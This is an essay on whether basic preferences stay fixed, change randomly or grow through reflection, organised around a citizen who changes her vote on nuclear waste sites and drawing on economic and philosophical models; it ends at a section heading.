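# Whether Preferences Are Fixed or Grow Through Reflection

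## What a preference is, and what it takes for one to change

A preference is a mental state that ranks one possible state of affairs over another and, in suitable conditions, guides choice. Preferences seem to change over a lifetime. For example, smokers come to hate smoke, and some people who never thought about the distant future come to care what happens centuries after their death. Philosophers, economists and psychologists disagree about what explains these changes, and in particular about whether a person's most basic wants ever change or only her information does.

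Suppose a country must choose between two sites for burying its nuclear waste. Site A is cheaper today, but Site B will stay sealed far longer. A citizen votes for A. She then spends a year studying the geology and the people who might live above the waste in ten thousand years, and when the vote is held again, she chooses B. What changed in her?

On the *fixed view*, her basic wants didn't change. She always wanted to avoid poisoning anyone, at a price the country could afford, and she learned that A would do this less well than she had thought. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker gave the best-known version of this view in 1977. On the *noise view*, the switch is random. Either she has a stable preference that comes out a little differently each time she votes, or her values formed by accident. On the *flat view*, which the psychologist Nick Chater defends, she never had a stored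 ranking of repositories and made up an answer both times. On the *growth view*, she came to want something new, or to want something old in a better worked-out way, because a year of thinking gave her reasons to.

As told, the story fits all four.

### Rankings, numbers and votes

Decision theorists write A ≻ B for "she prefers A to B" and A ∼ B for "she is indifferent between them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. A preference belongs to somebody, so "she prefers B" is a different claim from "B is better". It also always compares two things, which a desire need not do. By the meaning of the words, nobody can strictly prefer A to B and also strictly prefer B to A. Two further conditions are more controversial. A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to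 C. It is *complete* if, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent.

Before her year of study, the citizen had probably never compared two versions of the year 12,000, so her preferences were probably incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some can close in exactly one way, because the person already has a ranking that she can find by thinking or looking. Others can close in several ways, and nothing in her settles which it will be. Still others never close, as when a person cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda. The fixed view can easily explain the citizen's case if her gap could close in only one way, but if it could have closed in several, she had to form a preference she did not have.

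A *utility function* gives preferred options higher numbers, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. Only the order matters for this, so scores of 2 and 1 describe the same preference as scores of 900 and 3. Older economists used "utility" to mean pleasure, but the modern number records a ranking, whatever the person's grounds for it. To say how *much* someone prefers one thing to another, theorists look at gambles, and score a risky option by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

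A switch in her vote doesn't show whether she has changed her estimate of the risk or her scores for the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she scores a cheap site that holds at 100, an expensive site that holds at 90 and a cheap site that leaks at 40, and is certain that B, the expensive site, will hold. If she gives A a one-in-ten chance of leaking, A is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and she votes for A. If she then concludes from the geology that the chance is one in two, A drops to 70 and she votes for B, though her scores for the outcomes are unchanged. Suppose instead that the chance stays at one in ten, but she comes to care far more about whoever drinks the water, so that a leak now scores −60. A is then worth 84, and she again votes for B.

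Whether there is a fact about which of the two happened depends on what one takes a preference to be. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On the simplest version of this *revealed preference* approach, X is at least as good as Y for her if she picks X from some set that also contains Y. If we apply this rule to both her votes at once, she comes out indifferent between the sites, which is plainly wrong. If we apply it to each vote separately, she preferred A and then preferred B, and there is no further question about which of the two happened.

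Those who take preferences to be mental states can reply that a vote mixes beliefs with evaluations, as the arithmetic above shows, and that an account based only on the vote cannot separate them. They can also reply that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of winning a particular lottery prize and of how Paradise should be laid out. Preferences about the remote future are mostly of this kind, since the citizen can vote on a hole in the ground but cannot choose what the year 12,000 will be like.

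### Fundamental and derived preferences

Hold out two lottery tickets to someone, one in each hand, and let her take one. She won't care which. Tell her that the left-hand ticket has the winning number and she will care a great deal, though she wants nothing now that she didn't want a minute ago. Her preference for the left ticket is *derived*: she holds it because of a more fundamental preference, for winning over losing, together with a belief. A *fundamental* preference is one that no other preference of hers grounds or justifies. Keep asking her why she wants the ticket, and then why she wants the money, and sooner or later she runs out of further wants to cite and just likes one thing better than another. (A finite mind has no room for an endless chain of them, and a chain that loops back on itself justifies nothing.)

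*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) makes much the same distinction between "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" preferences. Someone who eats fish rather than meat to lower her cholesterol has an extrinsic preference for fish. Someone terminally ill can still have an intrinsic preference for being healthy, because intrinsic preferences don't depend on believing that what one prefers is attainable.

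A belief can change a derived preference by changing how likely an outcome seems or how good or bad it seems. A person who believes that fluoride prevents cavities will want fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it makes good teeth more likely. Her interest in winning a trip to Florida depends on the weather she expects there, which affects how good the prize is but not her chance of winning it. The citizen may have learned things of both kinds during her year. She might learn that the rock at A fractures, which makes a leak more likely, or that people will probably be farming the valley, which makes a leak worse without changing its likelihood. Either lesson can flip her vote without changing any fundamental preference, so the fixed view can use what she learned about people, as well as about rocks, to explain the change.

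Learning something can change more than a person's derived preferences. A sociable man opens a letter, reads that someone he loved has died, and permanently loses his taste for company. The information changed him, but he didn't infer from it, by way of something he already wanted, that evenings alone are better. So the citizen's year of study isn't enough to show that the fixed view is right about her. That depends on whether what she learned about those people connected with a want she already had or changed her in some other way.

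### Ranking worlds, being shaped by them, and wanting to want

It is easy to confuse preferences *about* the state of the world, preferences that *depend on* the state of the world, and preferences about one's own preferences.

The citizen ranks a world in which the valley is clean in ten thousand years above one in which it isn't. This is a preference between states of the world, however she came to have it. She may well have it only because of her circumstances. She had a year to spare, and if food had been scarce, she might have spent that year worrying about how to eat. A preference can depend on circumstances in this way without anything fundamental changing. For example, someone who wants an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun can have a single, constant ranking over combinations of weather and equipment.

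Cadilhac and colleagues offer a harder case. A woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. Then she eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and takes to turmeric at once. Now she ranks soup with turmeric above fish of any kind. She has gained an option, but she has also given up her old ranking, which put every fish dinner above every soup. Cadilhac and colleagues accept that this could be called a change of belief, since she discovered a possibility. But standard decision models list every possible outcome at the start and hold the basic scores constant, so they cannot represent her discovery. A defender of the fixed view can still say that she always wanted tasty food and has found some. The citizen is in a similar position if she had never considered that someone unable to read any warning she could write might dig into the waste.

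A *second-order preference* is a preference about which preferences to have. The smoker who would rather not want cigarettes has one. So does the citizen if she finds that she doesn't care about the people of the year 12,000 and wishes she did. Wishing for a preference may not be enough to acquire a genuine one. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a car salesman who makes himself want the useless accessories he sells so that he will be good at his job. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras, he remembers how he came to want them and doesn't act on the desire. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine.

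### Preferences about what one will never experience

Some people have long suspected that nobody can really have preferences about the year 12,000, because a person can value only her own experiences.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal span and that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be unconcerned just because they would already be dead. If so, something other than their own experiences matters to them. Scheffler grants that the thought of the asteroid is itself a distressing experience, and that this distress may matter to them too. But they would have nothing to be distressed about if the destruction of the earth didn't matter to them.

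That reply seems right, though the thought experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Scheffler conjectures about how people would react and admits that nobody can check his conjectures. The asteroid would also kill everyone's surviving friends and children, which would horrify even people with no concern for humanity in general. A variant in which humanity becomes infertile but everyone alive still gets a full life avoids this problem. Both the original scenario's thirty-day gap and people's reactions to it may also tell us little about concern for what happens in ten thousand years. The argument removes an objection in principle, but it doesn't show how much weight anyone gives to people so far in the future.

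The London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* points out that in ordinary life, people want their lovers to be faithful and not merely good at hiding infidelity. Parents also want their children to be happy after they themselves are dead.

*The Domain of Your Utility Function* (de Blanc, 2009) argues against a more technical form of the suspicion. In this form, the outside world can affect a person's decision only through her state of mind, so her utility function must be a function of states of mind, and when she compares outcomes she can only be comparing experiences she expects to have. De Blanc thinks this confuses her present mind with her future one. When the citizen weighs A against B, she pictures and weighs several possible futures in her present mind, but she can score each future by any feature she likes, such as how many people are alive in it and whether their water is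 clean. She doesn't have to score only how her future self feels, and in the year 12,000 she won't have a future self to consider.

One commenter on that post answers that an agent only ever has sense data to go on, so its utility function can only take sense data as input. This is fair as a point about evidence, since the citizen has to estimate the state of the valley from borehole records, but she is still estimating the state of the valley. Another commenter offers a test in which a man's best friend is dying and the man must choose between two pills. One will cure the friend but leave the man convinced for life that the friend had died. The other will let the friend die but leave the man convinced that he recovered, with occasional pleasant hallucinated conversations. Someone who valued only his own experiences would take the second pill, but most people would presumably take the first.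 In *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, JGWeissman (2010) describes the same gap between belief and reality in a designed agent, which can make itself believe that the world is in a state with one utility when its action produces a state with another.

Psychological egoism underlies all this. It is the doctrine that each person has one ultimate aim, her own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) tests it with the case of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. An egoist can say that the soldier was escaping a lifetime of guilt, but there is no reason to think this is true of every such soldier, and one who would feel guilty presumably already cares about doing right. The egoist can also say that the soldier served himself because he did what he most wanted, but this makes egoism trivially true. By that standard, he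 is as selfish as a soldier who shoves a comrade onto the grenade, since both do what they most want.

In experiments, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues found that people who feel more empathy help more, and then tested selfish explanations of this one at a time. High-empathy subjects helped no less when they had an easy way to end their discomfort without helping, or when they believed that nobody would know if they didn't help. Some subjects may have thought the discomfort would continue after they left, and empathy with a person in need is very different from concern for a valley in the year 12,000. Still, these results count heavily against the strong doctrine. They leave room for a weaker one, that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large. A vote for a more expensive repository, with the cost spread over a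 whole country, could easily be such a case.

An egoist might still suggest that infants at first want only their own good, learn that helping others brings it, and in time come to want the good of others for its own sake. If so, people do end up with ultimate aims beyond their own welfare, through a change in their fundamental preferences.

### Kinds of change

When new leak figures change the citizen's vote, they change her information without changing her fundamental preferences. Her values could also change, and this could happen in several ways.

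In *replacement*, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same question. She may have held that present taxpayers come before anyone not yet born, and now hold that a person's date of birth makes no difference. In *development*, she gains a new value and keeps the old one. She may come to care about remote people while still caring about public money just as much as before. In *refinement*, she keeps a value she already had and makes it more precise or better supported, by a standard she can endorse. For example, she may always have thought that people should clean up after themselves, but used to have only the neighbours in mind. Now she applies the rule to anybody the mess can reach, and thinks in hindsight that the narrower version was unjustified.

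A fixed-view theorist will say of the last of these that if the rule covered remote people all along, she merely found out what she wanted. But it may not have covered them. She could have sharpened it instead into a rule about messes that one's contemporaries have to live with, and nothing in the original value obviously ruled this out.

*Drift* is a lasting change in a person's values that no reason of theirs explains. In an example from Cadilhac and colleagues, a smoker gives up cigarettes because he decides that his health and an end to his friends' nagging matter more to him. He has a reason to quit, but he still craves cigarettes. Some months later he finds that he dislikes them, although he has learned nothing new and hasn't deliberated about it. His tastes have followed his habits. A person can welcome drift, as the ex-smoker presumably does, but being glad of a change afterwards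 is different from having had a reason for it. Likewise, if the citizen favours site B only because she spent a year eating lunch with geologists who favoured it, she has drifted, even if it is a good site.

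## The view that basic preferences stay fixed

People who listen to a lot of good music tend to want more of it. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall thought this was because the listener's tastes change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, answered that her tastes stay the same and she gets better at listening. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes," which people usually say when an argument has run out. Stigler and Becker meant that there is no point in arguing over tastes, just as there is none in arguing over the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

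So they hold both that a person's tastes don't change and that tastes hardly differ between people. The fixed view requires only the first claim. Someone could think, without contradiction, that each person has her own basic wants and keeps them for life.

### How music gets cheaper

Stigler and Becker depart from older consumer theory, in which people want the things they buy. In their account, people want more basic goods that no shop sells, such as music appreciation, euphoria or social distinction, and produce them from purchases, time and skill. A concert ticket, for example, is an input to music appreciation. Appreciation has no price in money, but it has a *shadow price*, which is Stigler and Becker's term for what a person must give up to produce one more unit of it.

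The listener's utility is U(M, Z), where M is the appreciation she gets from music and Z is everything else she enjoys. M depends on the hours she listens and on her stock of "music capital", S, which grows with past listening and education. The larger the stock, the more appreciation she gets from each hour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has ten free hours a week. An hour of music gives her S units of M, an hour spent on anything else gives her one unit of Z, and her utility is √M + √Z. At first S is 1, and she does best by listening for five hours, which gives √5 + √5, or about 4.47. Eight hours of music would give only √8 + √2, or 4.24. After some years of listening, S has risen to 4, so a unit of appreciation takes her fifteen minutes instead of an hour. Five hours would now give √20 + √5, or 6.71, but eight hours give √32 + √2, or 7.07, and no other split does better. She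 therefore listens for eight hours instead of five. Anyone who saw only how she spent her time would think she had come to love music more, but her utility function is exactly the same.

Stigler and Becker point out that skill doesn't always have this effect. Listening time is more likely to rise if her demand for appreciation is *elastic*, meaning that she wants a lot more of it when it takes less time to produce. If her utility were −1/M − 1/Z, she would again start at five hours, but would cut back to three hours and twenty minutes when S reached 4. She would still get more appreciation than before, and would spend the time saved on other things.

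This example leaves out foresight. A young listener who knows that practice builds skill has a reason to listen more than she would for today's enjoyment alone, while an old one has fewer years in which to benefit. Stigler and Becker use the same reasoning to explain why the young change their habits more than the old when a country develops. The old may have the same preferences, but their skills suit the world they grew up in, and new skills would take a long time to benefit them.

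### Heroin, fashion and advertising

With heroin, past use shrinks the stock, so each dose produces less euphoria. Suppose, under the second formula, that a user divides ten units of money between heroin and everything else. When S is 4, she spends 3⅓ units on heroin and gets 13⅓ units of euphoria. When S has dropped to 1, she spends 5 units on heroin and gets only 5 units of euphoria. She takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, though she values euphoria relative to other things exactly as before.

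Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand for heroin causes addiction to it, whereas most people would say that addiction makes demand inelastic. They predict that taxes on cigarettes, or prison for drug dealers, will have little effect on how much addicts use and will mostly make them poorer. A similar rise in the cost of a beneficial addiction, such as music, should reduce consumption much more. They also accept that a user who accurately foresaw the harm and started anyway is better off than if somebody had stopped her.

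Stigler and Becker argue that fashion, which looks like changing taste, comes from a stable desire for social distinction. People gain distinction by being early to adopt what others will soon approve of, so a garment that everybody owns no longer provides any. A person's standing also falls when her neighbours dress better, unless she spends more too. Stigler and Becker use this to explain why there is more fashion in clothes than in engine parts, which nobody sees, and more in furniture than in houses, which last too long to change with fashion. They also argue that advertising changes what buyers believe a product will do for them, whether or not the belief is true, but leaves their tastes unchanged.

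### Why not just say that tastes changed?

Stigler and Becker propose that economists keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, however subtle, to explain behavior, and assume that tastes are stable. They complain that tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom", since an economist who explains a rise in heroin use by a rise in the taste for heroin could explain any other rise or fall the same way. Explanations based on prices and incomes are more constrained because economists already have a theory of how people respond to them. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable, so they would judge the assumption by the explanations it yields. Economists still mostly work this way. In *What to Do about Preference Change?*, Hargreaves Heap (2024) objects that they have largely ignored preference change, although it creates problems for both their explanations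 and their advice.

Assuming that preferences are fixed seems sensible as a research policy, but it isn't evidence that they are. A detective who never accepts whim as a motive will probably solve more cases, even though some culprits did act on a whim.

Stigler and Becker are also open to a version of their own complaint. A critic in Mises Daily, which a free-market institute publishes, asks why heroin users don't switch to music, which gets better with practice, if they have the same tastes as music lovers. The critic objects that Stigler and Becker have only moved the differences between people out of "tastes" and into other variables. Stigler and Becker concede that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their music example has the same problem. Greater skill increases listening under one utility formula, reduces it under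 another, and makes no difference if utility is log M + log Z, so a theorist who chooses the formula after seeing how much someone listens can explain any result.

The best reply is that an economist needn't wait for the diary. Stigler and Becker say that economists can estimate how elastic someone's demand is from her response when the inputs become more expensive, then use that estimate to predict the effect of practice. For heroin, they can also check separately whether a dose loses its effect with use. This makes the theory testable, provided economists don't use the same evidence to classify an addiction and to test the theory. Stigler and Becker suggest using elasticity to decide whether a doubtful addiction is harmful or beneficial, and anyone who does that can't then count inelastic demand as a successful prediction about harmful addictions. The objection is hardest to answer when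 economists can measure the underlying good or the skill only through the behaviour they want to explain.

### Discovering preferences, and correcting for mistakes

If people have fixed preferences, their choices should not depend on trivial features of the situation, but they often do. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

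In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback before their choices reflect them. If so, the gap between choosers' and sellers' prices is an error due to inexperience. But even if experienced traders settled on one price for a mug, they might have discovered what it was worth to them all along, or they might have picked up a value from the market. One could test this by having similar people practise in markets with different prices. Preferences that existed from the start should come out the same in each market.

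Some welfare economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and, rather than wait for practice to remove them, try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

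Infante and colleagues object that this view pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell, including its lapses of attention and its dislike of losses, but they assume the agent inside is rational without offering any psychology of it. Being told that a mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it at $7.12 instead of $3.12, but this doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low. In another experiment they discuss, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, than if they chose after lunch. It is hard to say whether an agent free of such influences would want an apple or a Mars bar.

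A defender can reply that "true preference" may only be shorthand for what somebody would choose if she reasoned well, much as sugar is called soluble before anyone puts it in water. The term then doesn't imply a little person inside the head. Some mistakes are also easy to correct, and Infante and colleagues accept that a household paying a higher tariff for identical electricity has probably made one. But a worker might reason faultlessly to either the apple or the Mars bar, depending on what she thought about first, whereas sugar dissolves however it is stirred. If her choice does depend on that order, she has no single true preference to recover.

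### Can new information explain every change?

Theorists who think basic preferences stay fixed often describe the options in more detail. They replace "Site A" with many descriptions such as "Site A, leaking in the year 9400, with a village downhill", and assume a fixed ranking over all of them. Any change of mind about Site A then comes from learning which of these outcomes are likely.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, argue that learning can't always explain why preferences change. To learn by revising probabilities in the standard way, a person must already have been aware of every relevant outcome and given it some probability above zero. Learning also rules possibilities out for good, so it is hard to explain why someone keeps switching between two preferences as her surroundings change, unless she is assumed to have an enormous number of contingencies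 in mind. Dietrich and List also describe an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he will notice everything tempting about wine and want to drink. He is protecting himself against a change in his own preferences, which he would have no need to do if he expected only to learn something. They conclude that keeping the account of preferences simple in such cases requires an implausibly complicated account of the person's mind.

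Some of these objections can be answered. A short rule, such as "the fewer people poisoned, the better", can rank endless outcomes without anyone storing them one by one. The alcoholic may find it unpleasant to resist wine and stay outside to avoid the effort. The music lover became more skilled without necessarily learning any facts, so an objection to explaining everything by information doesn't apply to her.

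In Dietrich and List's model, preferences depend on the features a person attends to. They also suggest another reading of the model, which gives the fixed view a better reply. Perhaps the person has stable preferences over the options *as she perceives them*, and only her perception changes. Someone who thinks a latte and a flat white are the same drink will be indifferent between them. Once she can tell them apart, she may prefer one without any change in her underlying ranking. Dietrich and List think psychology may have to decide between the two readings. This reply avoids the huge stock of prior beliefs, but it means giving up the claim that all changes come from learning facts. It is also about as easy, after the event, to say "she saw it differently" as "her tastes changed".

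The philosopher Richard Bradley makes this kind of complaint about beliefs in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2008). In the first model, only a person's information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can her fundamental desires. The third model can represent everything the others can, so the case for fixed desires has to rest on simplicity. Bradley objects that the beliefs one must invent to keep tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. A fixed-view theorist can answer that beliefs can be tested separately from the choices they explain. If he thinks the citizen now expects Site A to leak, he can ask her what odds she would accept on a leak. If her odds have changed enough to explain her vote, he has good reason not to assume that her desires changed too,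 but otherwise Bradley's objection stands.

### Drugs, growing up and the brain

If preferences are mental states, something in the brain realises them, and heroin, injury and growing up all change the brain. It would be surprising if none of these changes ever altered a fundamental preference.

*Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) offers a basis for a reply. It treats past experiences and social influences as two stocks of capital, personal and social, and a defender could count changes in the brain as changes in the personal stock. Heroin would then damage whatever turns a dose into euphoria and leave the desire for euphoria unchanged. This is believable for a drug that loses its effect with use, but growing up is harder to explain this way. A child who finds babies boring at ten may long for one at thirty, and the defender has to say that she always wanted some deeper good, perhaps closeness,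 which babies could not yet give her. He may be right. But if a head injury leaves a loving father indifferent to his children, and the defender calls this a loss of capital too, it is hard to see what change in the brain he would accept as a change in basic preferences.

### The citizen's two votes

On the fixed view, the citizen's year of study changed her estimates but not her basic wants. Practice may also have made her better at working out what a leak would mean, much as it helped the listener get more out of each hour of music. Plott's hypothesis fits her less well, because she gets less feedback than someone who can buy a mug, regret it and sell it again. She has voted twice and will never see the results in the year 12,000.

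Stigler and Becker also say that stable preferences, consistently applied, rule out *discounting*, which means giving an outcome less weight the later it occurs. Their claim is about a person's own future consumption, and Becker later worked with Casey Mulligan on how people come to care more about their futures. But if one extends the claim to the repository, the citizen must have first chosen Site A because she misjudged what would happen there or what it would cost to prevent, not because ten thousand years seemed too far off to matter.

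One could in principle check this. Suppose that on the first day of her year, a geologist she trusted had given her the same figures she reached at the end for the chance of a leak and the number of people living downhill. If information explains the switch, she would have voted for Site B that day. If she would have believed every figure and still voted for Site A, something else changed during the year. A defender of the fixed view could say that she hadn't yet learned to take such figures in, but he would need evidence of that skill besides her vote, such as a test of how well she could trace the effects of a leak before and after her studies.

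## The view that changes in preference are noise

A defender of the fixed view has to explain the citizen's second vote by something she learned or a skill she picked up. On the noise view, there may be no such cause. Her votes may vary by chance around a stable preference (*expression noise*), or chance may have shaped her values when they first formed (*accidental origin*). Either claim can be true without the other, since a person might express sensible values erratically or absurd values consistently.

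### The same question, asked twice

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that people often give different answers when they compare the same two things on different occasions. Someone might call one handwriting sample better on Monday and the other better on Thursday. Thurstone concluded that her reaction to each sample fluctuates around a most common value, and that she picks whichever sample seems better at the time. He used how often she picks each one to measure how far apart they are for her. The gap is larger if she picks one of them 95 times in a hundred than if she picks it 55 times. Thurstone thought the same method worked for opinions on disputed public issues.

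Economists took this over by reading the perceived excellence of a sample as utility, a step that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) credits to the economists Jacob Marschak and Daniel McFadden. In the resulting *random utility model*, each option has a steady score v plus a random error, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a certain slightly lopsided bell curve, the chance that she chooses A over B is given by the *logit* formula:

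P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_A − v_B)/s))

Here s is the scale of the noise. As s shrinks towards zero, she always chooses the option with the higher steady score, and as s grows, her choice approaches a coin toss.

Suppose A scores one unit more than B and s is also 1. She then chooses A about 73% of the time. If we ask her twice, she chooses A both times in 53% of cases and B both times in 7%. Her answers differ in the other 39% or so (the figures are rounded), even though nothing about her has changed. If the gap were three units, she would choose A 95% of the time, and her two answers would differ only about 9% of the time. Expression noise therefore mostly explains changes in close calls. A vote between a cheap site and a safer one may well be a close call.

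### Whose randomness?

The 73% could also describe a thousand people, of whom 731 always vote for A and 269 always vote for B. McFadden used the formula this way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) contrasts him with psychologists such as Thurstone, who treated choice itself as a matter of chance. McFadden treated each person's choice as determined by her utilities, and the random term stood for what the analyst didn't know about her.

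Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, report McFadden's argument that the two readings are formally equivalent, because one person's chance of picking A on a given occasion can equal the chance that a randomly drawn person picks A. This holds for a single round of voting, but a second round can distinguish the two readings. About 393 of the thousand people will choose differently the second time if they all waver as Thurstone supposed, and none will if they are all steady.

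Even repeated votes may not show where the randomness comes from. Hess and colleagues point out that an analyst often can't distinguish a person's errors of perception from the analyst's own errors of measurement. If a pollster doesn't know that the citizen spent a year studying geology, he will count her switch as error, along with everyone else's slips. "Noise" in a statistical model is whatever the model leaves out, which can include excellent reasons for changing one's mind. So even if a logit formula fits people's votes well, that is no evidence that their changes of mind are random.

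A random utility model does not always have a stable preference underneath it. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes a general version that assigns a probability to every possible ranking of the options. In effect, a citizen draws a complete ranking at random each time she votes and then follows it. Suppose there are three sites and she draws from three equally likely rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. She then prefers A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. The question of which site she "really" prefers has no answer, even though she has a definite ranking at every moment. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes more generally that random utility models can violate even the weakest probabilistic version of transitivity.

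Someone who holds that the citizen has one stable preference and expresses it imperfectly needs a stronger model, such as the logit, in which the steady scores rank the options. The stronger model is also easier to refute. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities of this kind from an axiom which implies that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is on offer. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) states the axiom. If A and B each get half the votes, and the government then adds a second cheap site a mile from A and just like it, Luce's axiom implies that each site should get a third, so support for burying the waste in A's valley rises from a half to two thirds. But surely the two cheap sites would mostly split the old vote for A. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960, and McFadden later developed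 models in which similar options share some of their errors.

*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) suggests a way to measure a person's noisiness without relying on the choices in dispute. If people represent quantities noisily, then someone who is erratic at judging which of two numbers is larger should also be erratic at deciding how much money to give up for someone else. A noise theorist could test the citizen on numbers before she votes and predict how often she will contradict herself. The same approach implies that noise can bias choices as well as make them inconsistent, because people adjust an imprecise impression toward what they expected.

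### How blurred foresight can pass for impatience

This kind of bias can make a person look as if she cares less about the future than she does. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4 units of utility, and swerving now would mean a loss of 2. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1 unit, and she can't see this one well, so her best estimate stays near the average. With the variances the paper uses, drivers in her position estimate the loss at 1.3 units on average, so they stay on course and hit the hole, even though they care about what happens in the next ten seconds.

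The general argument takes only a few steps. Let u be how good or bad an outcome t years away would be, by the person's own standards. She can't observe u, but she can imagine the outcome, which gives her a signal s = u + ε. The error ε is zero on average, and its variance grows steadily with the delay, so it equals σ_ε² × t. She also has a prior expectation, based on other outcomes of the same sort, with mean μ and variance σ_u². If the prior and the errors both follow the normal bell curve, her best estimate is an average of the signal and μ, with each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). The weight on the signal is then

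D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε² t) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = σ_ε² / σ_u².

Her estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). If μ is zero, this is D(t) × s, and since her errors cancel out, her estimate averages D(t) × u. Someone who saw the outcome perfectly but discounted it by 1/(1 + αt), a pattern known as *hyperbolic* discounting, would value it the same way. But she is perfectly patient, and would give a harm in a hundred years the same weight as a harm today if she could see both equally well.

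The table gives the weight for two values of α, measured per year. The person in the second row forecasts with half the error variance of the person in the first.

| α | 10 years | 100 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.002 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Site B costs 10 units more than Site A today, and that A will leak in ten thousand years, causing harm that the citizen would value at 8,000 units if she saw it clearly. With α at 0.1, the leak seems on average about as bad as losing 8 units, so she votes for A. A year of study halves her error variance, so the leak now seems about as bad as losing 16 units, and she votes for B. An observer who assumed that she had seen the harm clearly both times would conclude that she had come to care twice as much about people in the far future, when only her forecast had improved.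 Gabaix and Laibson prove a version of this for an imaginary researcher who fits a discount function to such a person's choices and finds one, although she doesn't discount at all.

They can also look like the reverse, depending on the prior. Gabaix and Laibson give several reasons for setting its mean, μ, near zero, one being that good and bad events are both common. But if μ is 1 and α is 0.1, a harm of 1 unit seems neutral from ten years away and mildly pleasant from further off. If the citizen had instead started with an exaggerated dread of anything nuclear, studying the geology might have lowered her estimate of the harm, and she would have seemed to care less about the people of the year 12,000.

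Gabaix and Laibson had in mind rewards that a person will experience herself, so applying the model to that year also extends it beyond what they intended. The mathematics allows this, since u can be anything she cares about, but the assumption that errors grow steadily for ten thousand years is harder to accept. Her uncertainty about who will live in the valley might reach its maximum after a few centuries, because by then she has no idea. If the error variance stops growing, the apparent discounting stops growing too.

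Blurred foresight and real impatience can both lead people to reverse their choices as time passes, but a wish to restrict one's later choices suggests more than blurred foresight. With α at 0.1, someone offered 2 units in a hundred years or 3 units in a hundred and ten will on average value them at 0.18 and 0.25, and so lean towards waiting. When the 2 units are available immediately, the 3 units are still ten years away and she values them at 1.5 on average, so she takes the 2. Her underlying preference hasn't changed, and she doesn't want to restrict her later choices because she expects to see better by then. The alcoholic who stays out of the bar does want to restrict his, so blurred foresight can't fully explain his behavior. Gabaix and Laibson note that most experiments find only a weak demand for such commitments and little willingness to pay for them.

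Gabaix and Laibson also cite an experiment on monkeys. In an abstract computer task, the monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, but in a foraging task with the same timing they hardly discounted at all. Their concern for the next few seconds is unlikely to have depended on what was on the screen, so this looks like good evidence that confusion can look like impatience. The finding that people with higher IQ scores choose more patiently is weaker evidence, since they might really be more patient. Experiments in which people picture the future more vividly are also relevant. Gabaix and Laibson accept that ordinary discounting exists alongside the effect they describe.

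In their model, the direction of the citizen's change comes from study, not from chance. Study removed some of the noise that had blurred her view of the leak, while her preferences stayed the same. This is very close to the fixed view's account of her.

### Values that nobody chose

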